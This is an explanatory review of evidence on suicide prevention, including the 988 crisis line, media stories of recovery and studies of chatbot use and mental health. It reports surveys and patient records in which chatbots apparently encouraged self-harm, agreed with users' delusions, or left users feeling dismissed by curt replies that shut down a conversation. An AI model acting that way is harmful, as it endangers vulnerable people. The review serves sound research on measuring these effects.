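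Any such effect would have had to reach a very large audience. The model predicted about 4,470 suicides in the 34 days. The MTV awards had 5.4 million viewers, fewer than 2% of Americans, and at the average rate about 75 of them would have died by suicide in that time. Far more people heard the song on the radio or online, since it reached number three in the charts that September. If a third of the country heard it, the suicide rate among those listeners would have had to fall by about 16%. That would be remarkable for one song, especially as *13 Reasons Why* had attracted more than 15 times as many Twitter users as the song did.

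Chance could explain part of the difference. An estimate that only just reaches statistical significance is likely to be too large, because a smaller one would have missed the threshold. The song may well have prevented some suicides, but probably far fewer than 245.

According to Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, earlier peaks in calls to the Lifeline had almost always followed harmful events such as celebrity suicides, when deaths often rose too. A jump in calls alone therefore cannot show whether a broadcast did good or harm.

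On 9 January 2022 the Belgian singer Stromae sang "L'enfer", about his own suicidal thoughts, live on French television. Notredame, Saint-Dizier and colleagues, in *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae's song L'enfer* (2025), found a burst of tweets about the singer but no increase in calls to the national helpline. They found an effect on hospital admissions for suicide attempts in one young age group, but not in the general population. They recommend that celebrities who speak about suicidal experiences include prevention messages, to reduce the risk of contagion. The contrast with Logic's song suggests that putting the helpline number in the song may have mattered, although the two songs differed in many other ways.

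### Experiments with stories of recovery

Randomized trials can test whether a story itself changes how people feel. In a typical trial, some participants read a newspaper article about a person who overcame a suicidal crisis, and others read an article of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as flu vaccination or a local building project.

Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained individual data from all eight trials they could find, with 2,350 participants in Austria and Australia. Their main analysis covered the 569 people with some vulnerability to suicide in the six trials of personal stories. Suicidal ideation was 0.22 standard deviations lower among those who had read or watched the stories (95% interval 0.04 to 0.39). At that difference, about 59% of people given a recovery story would score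 below the control group's average, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

Among all participants in the same six trials, the difference was only 0.06, and the interval ran from a reduction of 0.24 to an increase of 0.11. The benefit seems to be limited to vulnerable people, who may identify more strongly with the person in the story. However, the researchers chose to focus on vulnerable people only after registering their plan, and in three of the six trials "vulnerable" meant only that a person had scored in the upper half of the sample on suicidal ideation. According to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, earlier trials had all used the general population or people recruited online, so they don't show how people in psychiatric care would respond.

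The researchers describe the benefit as lasting up to four weeks, but their data hardly support this. Three of the six trials measured ideation immediately after the story, and two measured it a week later. The only trial with a four-week follow-up tested a three-hour television documentary about men who had coped with crises. Among its vulnerable viewers, the difference in ideation was 0.02, which is close to zero. The documentary made men in general more willing to seek help, but across the four trials that measured attitudes or intentions about seeking help, the effect on vulnerable people was unclear.

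The meta-analysis pooled only trials run by members of its own team. Independent researchers judged none of the trials to be at high risk of bias, but replication by other groups would still be valuable, particularly outside Austria and Australia. The Medical University of Vienna's *Social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts* (2025) describes a newer experiment in which influencers' posts about hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts. This extends the result to another medium, but the researchers were also based in Austria, at two Viennese universities.

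No trial of this kind could use deaths as its outcome. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5.5% fall in suicides, a trial with two equal groups would need about 9,800 deaths. At the world's average suicide rate, the trial would have to follow nearly 100 million people for a year. Even in a group where 1% died by suicide each year, it would need about a million participants. Researchers would also have a duty to help anyone they found to be in danger, which would change the outcome they were trying to measure.

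The trials therefore use suicidal ideation as a surrogate for suicide deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues argue that lowering ideation across a large part of the population would probably prevent some deaths. That is reasonable, but we can't tell how many from a small drop in questionnaire scores ten minutes after people read an article.

### The sceptics and the reply

Reviews of the wider literature give much less support to a protective effect. Of the 98 original studies that Domaradzki reviewed, 69 found that media coverage increased suicides, 16 found no effect and nine had mixed results. Only four found protection, and they concerned newspaper strikes or new reporting guidelines rather than stories of coping. Domaradzki notes that an earlier review of 56 studies, Sisask and Värnik's *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (2012), did not confirm a protective effect. In Toronto, Sinyor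 and colleagues found that most of the supposedly protective features of newspaper articles were not linked to fewer suicides.

But counting studies mainly shows what researchers chose to investigate. Sisask and Värnik acknowledged that there was more research on harm than on protection, and their review appeared four years before the first of the eight trials. Domaradzki left out studies of social media, awareness campaigns meant to encourage help-seeking, and people's attitudes after watching films about suicide. These are some of the areas where a benefit would be most likely to appear. In the Toronto articles, most protective features were so rare that the study could easily have missed an effect.

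Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) replied more directly in *Is the narrative the message?*, which reanalysed the Toronto data with Sinyor. They argued that readers respond to a whole story, so testing its elements one at a time could miss the effect. For instance, a helpline number at the end of a graphic account of a death might do little good. They therefore compared three groups of articles: 355 that had at least one protective element and no suicidal behaviour, 2,882 that described a celebrity's suicide or another person's suicide and its method, and the rest. Suicides declined in the four weeks after the protective articles, rose or levelled off after the harmful ones, and changed little after the rest.

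The argument is sensible, but the reanalysis adds little evidence for it. Hawley and colleagues had to infer the narrative from features that coders had recorded for another purpose, so an article could count as protective because it listed a helpline, even if it told no one's story. There were also about 14 harmful articles a week, so almost every protective article appeared alongside several harmful ones and was followed by the same deaths. As in the Austrian study, the researchers treated these articles as independent. The randomized trials provide better evidence against the sceptics' view, but on a narrower question.

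### Looking for benefit as well as harm

A study designed only to detect harm can't find a benefit. If researchers test 40 broadcasts that have no effect, about one will seem by chance to raise suicides significantly, and about one will seem to lower them significantly. If the researchers report the fall only as "no evidence of harm", a later reviewer will count one harmful broadcast and no protective ones. Research on chatbots would have the same bias if it counted only the conversations that ended badly. Looking only for benefits would cause the opposite error, which may affect the Papageno trials because they tested only stories that their designers expected to help.

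Even a study that tests for both increases and decreases in deaths can miss effects that cancel out. Domaradzki describes research by Romer and two colleagues in which deaths rose overall after suicide news, especially among younger people, but fell among those aged 25 to 44. The age difference could be due to chance.

Researchers can look for such differences in randomized trials by measuring vulnerability before anyone sees the story. They can also change one element of the story at a time, which is impossible in a time series of a real event. Several trials compared personal stories with articles offering advice from a doctor or another expert. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added messages from peers and professionals to their analysis, the reduction in ideation among vulnerable people shrank from 0.22 to 0.13, and the confidence interval just included no effect. This hints that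 the personal story matters, and *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reaches a similar view of the earlier research.

Logic's audience got a personal story, a memorable tune, a celebrity's endorsement and a phone number together, so national figures cannot show which of them led people to call. A trial could play the song to one group with the number and to another without it, then record who contacted a crisis line. Because calls are far more common than deaths, this trial would need fewer participants than one that measured deaths.

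## The 988 crisis line, evaluated in two ways

A telephone crisis line has more in common with a chatbot than a song or a television series does. The answer callers get depends on what they say, and they usually call because they are already in distress. Comparing callers with everyone else would therefore be confounded by indication, just as comparing chatbot users with non-users is. Some people may even be choosing between a crisis line and a chatbot. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* describes a survey of American adults under 50 in which far more named generative AI than the 988 line as a possible source of support. Unlike chatbots, however, crisis lines have trained counsellors, who can put a caller in touch with a local crisis team.

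*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports that nearly 98% of suicidal callers thought the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from ending their lives. These callers cannot be sure that the call saved them, just as people who credit a chatbot with their survival cannot be sure, and Litman's estimate implies that most of these callers would have survived anyway. A recent review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found nine studies of crisis lines, and in all of them callers were less distressed after the call. Regression to the mean could explain part of this improvement, because people tend to call when they feel worst.

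Changes to the American line in 2022 let researchers study deaths instead. On 16 July that year, 988 replaced the ten-digit number in Logic's song, and the federal government spent more than $1.5 billion expanding the service. Calls, texts and chats rose from about 277,000 in June 2022 to more than 600,000 a month by 2025, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Two teams have since studied whether suicides fell as a result and reached very different conclusions.

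### Fewer deaths than forecast

In a *JAMA* study published in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena used an interrupted time series, with American death records from 1999 onwards, to forecast suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that the model predicted 39,901 suicides between July 2022 and December 2024, with a 95% interval of 38,924 to 40,878. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11.0%.

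Most of this gap reflects a real fall in deaths rather than a forecast that rose too steeply. *Provisional Estimates of Suicide by Demographic Characteristics* (Curtin, Garnett and Ahmad, 2023) gives official rates that average roughly 17.1 suicides per 100,000 people aged 15 to 34 in 2021 and 16.4 in 2022. *US suicide rate declines 2%* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the rate then fell to 15.9 in 2023 and 15.2 in 2024. Even if the researchers had assumed that the rate would stay at its 2021 level, deaths in 2023 and 2024 would have been about 9% below expectation.

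It is less clear that the fall began with 988. Curtin and colleagues found that the rate among people aged 15 to 24 was 9% lower in 2022 than in 2021, and more than half of 2022 came before the launch. Becker's Behavioral Health describes the decline at ages 15 to 34 as a trend from 2021. However, yearly averages can't show when the rate began to fall. A rate that stayed at 17.1 until July 2022 and then dropped at once to 15.7 would give the same average for the year. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) puts the rate at nearly 18 in 2022. This is above the official full-year figures, so it may describe a peak shortly before the launch.

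The forecast's interval also looks too narrow, at about 2.4% either side of the prediction. If the underlying trend changed by two percentage points a year, the 30-month total would move by about 2.5%, and suicide trends sometimes change by more than that. The American rate for all ages climbed from 1999 to a peak in 2018 and began to climb again in 2020, according to the Harvard Gazette. A forecast made in 2018 would probably have predicted more deaths than occurred over the following year, even though no new crisis number had launched.

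Patel and colleagues ran several checks for other explanations. They used cancer deaths among young people as a negative control, and those deaths did not change. A general improvement in young people's survival is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in suicides, but a stronger economy or the end of the pandemic could reduce suicides without affecting cancer deaths. Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work quoted in the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, considers the end of the pandemic an important rival explanation. Suicides stayed below the forecast when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the model, which suggests that those years did not distort the forecast but does not show what lowered suicides afterwards.

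The comparison with England is more useful here because the pandemic ended there too. England didn't change its crisis line in a similar way, and the researchers found no comparable fall in suicides among its young people. This is evidence against any cause that would have affected both countries equally. But England is only one country, and young people there may have experienced the pandemic and its end differently.

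Americans aged 65 and over, who are less likely to use 988, had 4.5% fewer suicides than predicted. Harvard Gazette presents them as a second group that may have benefited, while AJMC treats the result as a check on the main finding. These interpretations partly conflict. If 988 hardly reached older people, something else lowered their suicides, and it may also have affected younger people. Subtracting the 4.5% would leave a fall of 6.5% at ages 15 to 34, or about 2,600 fewer deaths than predicted.

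The choice of age group is another reason for caution. According to Harvard Gazette, the researchers saw only a slight effect across all ages, then found the larger decline at ages 15 to 34 when they divided the data. The choice makes sense because young adults use the line most, and chance could hardly produce a gap this large. But the group with the largest decline is also the one most likely to have improved for some other reason. Data on emergency visits give little support for a change across the whole age range. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* reports that such visits, as a share of all emergency visits, fell by 20.8% among 12- to 17-year-olds between 2021 and 2025 but rose in the age groups 26 and older.

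### More calls, fewer deaths?

If 988 was responsible, deaths should have fallen most where its use grew most. Patel and colleagues compared the ten states where answered calls increased most with the ten where they increased least.

| States | Increase in monthly calls | Suicides at ages 15–34, compared with forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the largest increases | 146.2% | −18.2% (−21.1% to −15.2%) |
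| Ten with the smallest increases | 23.6% | −10.6% (−13.2% to −7.9%) |

The difference between the groups is the best evidence in the study that 988 itself mattered. But suicides were 10.6% below forecast where calls grew by less than a quarter. A straight line through the two results implies that suicides would have been about 9% below forecast in a state where calls did not grow at all, so most of the national decline would have had some other cause.

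The results for the 30 states in the middle seem to break the pattern. The ten states with the largest increases in calls, which include New York and Virginia, have about a sixth of the country's population. If suicides were 18.2% below forecast there and 11.0% below nationally, they must have been a little under 10% below in the rest of the country. That is a smaller gap than in the ten states where calls grew least, so the 30 middle states must have had the smallest gap, despite larger increases in calls than those ten. This calculation is approximate, because separate forecasts for groups of states need not add up to the national one.

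Ueda-Ballmer, who ran the survey on sources of support, told Scientific American that states where 988 use grew most may also have invested more in other suicide prevention. Those other efforts could have lowered suicides even without 988.

The line also did not reach most people in crisis. Psychiatric Times (2026) cites pilot research from 2023 in which 83% of adults who had sought help for a crisis in the past year had not contacted 988. If the other 17% accounted for 17% of expected suicides, 988 would have had to prevent about two-thirds of those suicides to lower the total by 11%. Young people's greater use of the line lowers that share, and publicity for 988 may have helped some people who never called. Even so, an 11% decline is more believable than the claim that 988 caused all of it.

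### Comparing changes between states

Hansen, Kannan and Zhang compared changes across states, so they did not need a national forecast. This method is called difference-in-differences, and Felton also used it to compare girls with other groups. Suppose one state could answer few of its own crisis calls before 2022, and another could answer nearly all of them. New funding then lets both answer every call.

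| Imaginary state | Suicides per 100,000 before | Suicides per 100,000 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap in capacity | 16 | 14 | −2 |
| Small gap in capacity | 14 | 13 | −1 |

The state with the small gap gained little capacity, so its fall of 1 is an estimate of what would have happened in the other state without the extra capacity. On that assumption, the first state's rate would have fallen from 16 to 15. It actually fell to 14, so the estimated effect is

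(14 − 16) − (13 − 14) = −1 suicide per 100,000.

The method compares changes in rates, so the states can start at different rates. But researchers must assume that the states' rates would have changed by the same amount if neither had gained capacity, which is called the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the rates moved together before the policy, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

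In *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, published in August 2026, Hansen, Kannan and Zhang measured each state's gap as the number of calls that went to the state before 988 but that its own centres did not answer. After the launch, states with larger gaps answered more calls themselves, and a larger share of their calls, but suicides did not detectably fall in those states relative to the others. The researchers say their estimates are precise enough to exclude "even modest short-run reductions". They also found no significant improvement in wider measures of mental health.

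This comparison is fairer than ranking states by how much their calls grew, because a state's prevention efforts after July 2022 could have increased its calls but could not have changed its earlier gap. Sorting states by that gap removes an obvious source of bias, though not every difference between them.

### How both results could be right

The forecast study measures the combined effect of everything that happened after July 2022, including the shorter number, the publicity and the extra staff, whereas Hansen and colleagues isolated the effect of extra capacity in the states that had lacked it. If the shorter number prevented equally many deaths per 100,000 people in every state, their method would subtract this benefit along with every other national change. In the example above, suppose that the shorter number lowered both states' rates by 1 and the extra capacity did nothing. The rates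 would fall to 15 and 13, and the estimated effect would be zero even though 988 had saved lives in both states.

The extra capacity may also have changed less than the word "gap" suggests. According to KFF, calls a state doesn't answer go to national backup centres, whose counsellors may know less about local services. So the new funding often changed who answered a call, rather than whether anyone did. Finding no fall in deaths when states answer more of their own calls does not show that having a crisis line makes no difference.

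The studies also cover different age groups. Patel and colleagues' main result covers only people aged 15 to 34, while Hansen and colleagues report on suicide mortality in general. A shortfall of 4,372 deaths over 30 months is about 1,750 a year, or roughly 3.5% of all American suicides. If the effect was 4% in states with large gaps and 3% in the rest, a difference-in-differences analysis would have to detect a difference of one percentage point. The studies conflict on this point only if the "modest" reductions that Hansen and colleagues rule out include one that small.

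The two studies disagree more directly about what happened when states answered more calls. Patel and colleagues found larger falls in suicides in the states where answered calls grew most. Hansen and colleagues found no such benefit where answered calls grew because of an earlier shortage. Their result weakens the argument that the extra calls caused the larger falls, but it doesn't explain the national decline.

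Patel's team would need to compare states by their earlier capacity to overturn Hansen and colleagues' conclusion, and find a larger fall among 15- to 34-year-olds where the gaps in capacity had been larger. Another national forecast would not be enough, however precise. Hansen and colleagues could not overturn the 11% estimate by comparing states alone, because every state got the new number on the same day. They would need to show that the decline began before July 2022, or that the same forecasting model often missed by as much in earlier periods. If they found no effect at ages 15 to 34 in their own design, that would undermine Patel's comparison of states but not the forecast.

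*Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation* describes plans for another test, a difference-in-differences study of the telephone fees that some states have introduced to pay for 988. Its outcomes include suicide attempts and emergency visits as well as deaths, which should make smaller effects easier to detect. But because states choose whether to charge the fee, the researchers will still have to separate its effect from the effects of other things those states do.

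The dispute over 988 suggests that it would be hard to measure the effect of chatbots from national suicide figures. Researchers had an exact launch date, public monthly counts of calls in each state and nearly complete death records, but they still disagree about whether the line prevented any deaths. Chatbot use has grown over several years and through many versions, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison, although the rollout of a particular feature might provide one.

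Chatbots complicate the evaluation of 988. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after 988 launched, and many young people now ask chatbots for advice when they are distressed. A forecast that started in December 2022 could find much the same shortfall in young people's suicides, and someone could credit it to ChatGPT with almost as much reason as to 988. The English figures would count against that claim, because ChatGPT was available in England too.

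## Surveys and trials of people who use chatbots

Studies of individuals can record who uses chatbots, which national suicide figures don't, and can measure problems far more common than suicide, such as depression and suicidal thoughts. But their results depend heavily on study design. In 2026 Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and seven colleagues published two studies of AI use and depression in American adults, with results that seem to conflict.

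### Two studies by the same researchers

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression with a total score from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Of the people who used AI every day, 32.0% scored that high, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% interval 1.15 to 1.46).

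Some details of the survey fit poorly with the idea that AI was causing depression. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher for depression, but those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. Personal use was clearly associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. This could be because personal conversations with AI were harmful or because unhappy people were more likely to start them. The paper's summary says the association was strongest among younger users, but the largest increase was at ages 45 to 64, and the result for ages 18 to 24 was not statistically significant.

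All the answers came from a single survey, so nobody knows whether the depression or the AI use came first. Perlis and colleagues wrote that their results were equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, and neither causing the other.

The same researchers surveyed people over time, from June 2024 to January 2025, for *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). They compared adults who used AI at least several times a week with those who used it less or not at all. By the follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores had changed by 0.18 points less than the others', a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59).

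The upper end of that interval is below the roughly one-point gap in the other survey. The two studies defined frequent use differently, but if the second study's assumptions hold, a few months of AI use could not explain the whole gap. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as saying that earlier survey findings "may have arisen from confounding".

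### How users can look worse off when chatbots do nothing

Confounding by indication can distort surveys of suicidal thoughts, just as it made chatbots look harmful in the earlier example of 1,000 young people. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, 5.2% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide. Imagine 10,000 adults with that rate, of whom 2,000 are in distress. Suicidal thoughts occur in 20% of the distressed adults and 1.5% of the others. Chatbots have no effect on anyone, but 40% of the distressed adults confide in one, compared with 15% of the others.

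| Imaginary group | Chatbot users with suicidal thoughts | Non-users with suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| In distress | 160 of 800 (20%) | 240 of 1,200 (20%) |
| Not in distress | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) | 102 of 6,800 (1.5%) |
| Everyone | 178 of 2,000 (8.9%) | 342 of 8,000 (4.3%) |

Users have about twice the rate of suicidal thoughts, although using a chatbot makes no difference within either group.

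Surveys suggest that distressed people turn to chatbots more than others do. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) describes an English survey in which nearly 3% of adolescents had used a chatbot for mental health support, with much higher use among vulnerable and marginalized young people. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people used it for company or escape. The symptoms in that study came before the dependence, an order that a single survey cannot establish.

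The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people with existing vulnerabilities may both use AI more and be more likely to have it amplify their symptoms. It also says that systematic studies are lacking and that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

### Imitating a trial with survey data

Perlis and colleagues' second study was a target trial emulation, an analysis of observational data that copies a randomized trial as closely as possible. Researchers first describe the trial they would run if they could, specifying who could take part, what each group would do, when follow-up would start, which outcome they would measure and how they would compare the groups. A trial of AI use might assign half the adults in a sample to use it several times a week and the other half to use it rarely, then measure their depression some months later.

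The researchers then look in existing data for people who happened to do what each group in the trial would have done. The emulation also needs a clear starting date, so that researchers can treat earlier symptoms as a starting difference and later ones as a possible effect. In a real trial, that date is when people join a group and follow-up begins.

Because nobody assigned these people to their groups at random, the researchers must also make the groups comparable. One common method is to weight people by how unusual their choice was. In the example above, 40% of distressed people used a chatbot, so each distressed user counts as 2.5 people (1 divided by 0.4). Only 15% of the others did, so each of those users counts as about 6.7 people. The weighted users then represent all 10,000 adults, and the number with suicidal thoughts is

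160 × 2.5 + 18 × 6.67 = 520, or 5.2%.

The same calculation for the non-users also gives 5.2%. The false doubling disappears because weighting gives both groups the same share of distressed people.

But weighting can correct only for what researchers have measured. Suppose the questionnaire misclassified half of the distressed people as not distressed. After weighting, the rates would still be about 7.5% for users and 4.7% for non-users, a ratio of 1.6. A careful analysis of poor measurements could therefore find a substantial effect where none exists.

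The biggest practical weakness of Perlis and colleagues' emulation is that only 3,109 of the 19,099 people returned for the follow-up. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the follow-up included about 470 of them. People who become severely depressed may be less likely to fill in another survey. If people harmed by AI were especially likely to drop out, the study would have missed much of the harm.

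Many frequent users had probably used AI for months before the first survey. Their starting scores would already reflect any early harm or benefit, so the study mainly estimates the effect of continuing to use AI. A trial of people who had never used AI could also measure the effect of starting.

The study also counted every kind of AI use together, so someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet three times a week was in the same group as someone who spent every evening confiding in a chatbot. This could hide a serious effect. If one in ten frequent users confided in a chatbot and doing so raised their scores by three points, the average for all frequent users would rise by only 0.3 points, well within the study's margin of error.

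Perlis and colleagues looked for groups of people who reacted differently, using generalized causal forests, a technique that repeatedly splits the data to find characteristics that go with larger or smaller effects. They found no clear differences, but a few hundred frequent users are too few to reveal a harm that affects only a handful of them. The researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out large effects in a very small group.

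The data also end in January 2025 and cover only adults. Companies have since replaced the chatbots that participants used, and the share of young Americans who ask chatbots for mental health advice has grown.

Most importantly, the study measured depression rather than self-harm. One PHQ-9 item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, but it contributes at most three of the 27 points. Suicides are far too rare to study this way, since fewer than one would be expected in a year among 3,109 people. The emulation therefore provides fairly good evidence that ordinary AI use did not make the average adult much more depressed over a few months, but very little evidence about self-harm.

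### Young people and people already at risk

Nobody seems to have followed a group of young chatbot users to find out how many harmed themselves. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in August 2026 and found no prospective studies of how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or their use of treatment. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message. A prospective study would be practical because suicidal thoughts are common enough among teenagers. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide.

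The available surveys rely on young people's own accounts of what chatbots have done. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

These figures are alarming but hard to interpret. Some respondents may have been role-playing with a companion app or testing what a chatbot would say, and others may have misunderstood the question or answered as a joke. Adolescents in distress are also more likely to bring up self-harm, which gives a chatbot more opportunities to reply badly. Even if every answer was accurate, the survey does not show how many adolescents acted on what they read. It does suggest that harmful replies may be more common in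 everyday use than in researchers' tests of the most popular general chatbots.

Another survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), focused on adults with mental health problems who used AI for emotional support. Of its 202 participants, 37.1% reported active suicidal thoughts in the past year, about seven times the share of American adults who report serious thoughts of suicide. The high rate mostly reflects who took part, since 94.6% had received a psychiatric diagnosis at some point. Nearly half were in therapy, and only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year, so most had not replaced it with a chatbot.

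The researchers asked whether a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. When they compared these experiences with outcomes, they adjusted for distress and suicidal thoughts. This is a sensible way to reduce confounding, but in a one-off survey it would also hide part of any harm that chatbots did by making people more distressed. The researchers could avoid this only by measuring distress before the conversations.

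*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Participants who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and less contact with other people seemed to explain it. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the results were similar without them.

This study lasted a year, much longer than most trials, so it could detect slow changes that shorter trials would miss. But a person whose relationship ended between the two surveys might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company, even if the chatbot did no harm. To account for people who dropped out, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results. The correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out, which nobody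 can fully check. Well-being, like depression, is also only loosely related to self-harm.

Researchers also know very little about what users do after a chatbot recommends help. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported contacting a crisis line, even though chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

Many users may refuse a chatbot's advice to seek outside help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) simulated such refusals in 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots. Every chatbot recommended outside help after the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. When the user declined, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it immediately, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through ten refusals. The chatbots asked what was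 stopping the user in only 2% of the replies that urged them to seek help after a refusal. The study can't show which approach is safer because no real people took part. Repeating the advice might persuade some people to seek help but drive others away.

### Patient records

Psychiatric records come closest to clinical evidence on self-harm. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found mentions for 126 patients and judged that the notes of 38 were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such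 as to understand their illness or feel less lonely.

These numbers cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots harm patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and mentioned them for only about one patient in 430, so most patients' use of them probably went unrecorded. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, as calling the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but many benefits may also have gone unrecorded, and staff are probably more likely to note that a chatbot reinforced a patient's delusions than that it cheered someone up.

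Østergaard argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. That is a reasonable precaution for delusions, because chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is unhelpful when a user has a delusion. The records offer much less support for a similar conclusion about suicide. They include only six cases and no comparison group, so they cannot show whether self-harm was more common among patients who used chatbots. The researchers themselves say the records are not evidence of a causal effect.

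A much smaller study, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, suggests that chatbots might do harm by making people feel rejected. It covers 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, 12 of whom described stress related to AI. Three of those 12 said their suicidal thoughts had become worse after a chatbot's replies left them feeling rejected or dismissed. If that happens often, a cautious reply that shuts down a conversation could be as dangerous for some people as an overly agreeable one. But three patients are too few to show how common it is, and their thoughts might have become worse anyway.

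Journalists sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Dupré (2026) describes a paper that drew on existing research to link heavy chatbot use to self-harm and other problems. The headline says chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms, but the paper could not establish causation from the available studies.

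Researchers plan to search the records of South London and Maudsley, a mental health service, to learn which patients use chatbots and how. Their results will have the same gap as the Danish ones if staff write about chatbots only when something goes wrong. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* suggests questions that clinicians could ask, including whether a patient has talked to an AI about suicide or turned to one in a crisis. If clinicians asked every patient and recorded the answers, researchers could compare later self-harm among users and non-users who had been equally ill at the start.

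### Randomized trials

Randomized trials avoid confounding by indication. Most so far have tested whether chatbots relieve depression, anxiety or loneliness. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of research on adolescents and young adults, pooled 17 comparisons. Depression was 0.43 standard deviations lower in the chatbot groups (95% interval 0.23 to 0.62), so about two-thirds of people given a chatbot would score below the control group's average. Results varied widely between comparisons (I² = 81%).

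The most reliable benefits came from chatbots that choose from prepared replies, followed by those that use fixed rules. Generative chatbots, which compose new replies as ChatGPT does, may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The combined result for all chatbots is therefore weak evidence about the products that most people use.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* randomly assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy. One version included generative AI and the other was rule-based, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. This design is good for isolating the effect of generative AI, but because both groups used a chatbot, it can't show whether either version was better than no chatbot. The trial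 lasted two weeks, with no follow-up.

A longer trial, described in ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), assigned university students in psychological distress to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the students who used the AI had lower anxiety than those in group therapy. But a product designed for treatment may have quite different effects from a general chatbot, and lower anxiety does not necessarily mean less self-harm.

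Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only completed the assessments, which let them compare ChatGPT with no chatbot. But with about 62 people in each group, a trial has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, which is larger than the average in the meta-analysis. At the national rate, only about three people in each group would have had serious suicidal thoughts.

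Companion chatbots have had less favourable results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial is evidence against a large, rapid harm to the typical participant, but it can't rule out the slower decline that *Living with AI Companions* reports over a year among people who had chosen to use a companion.

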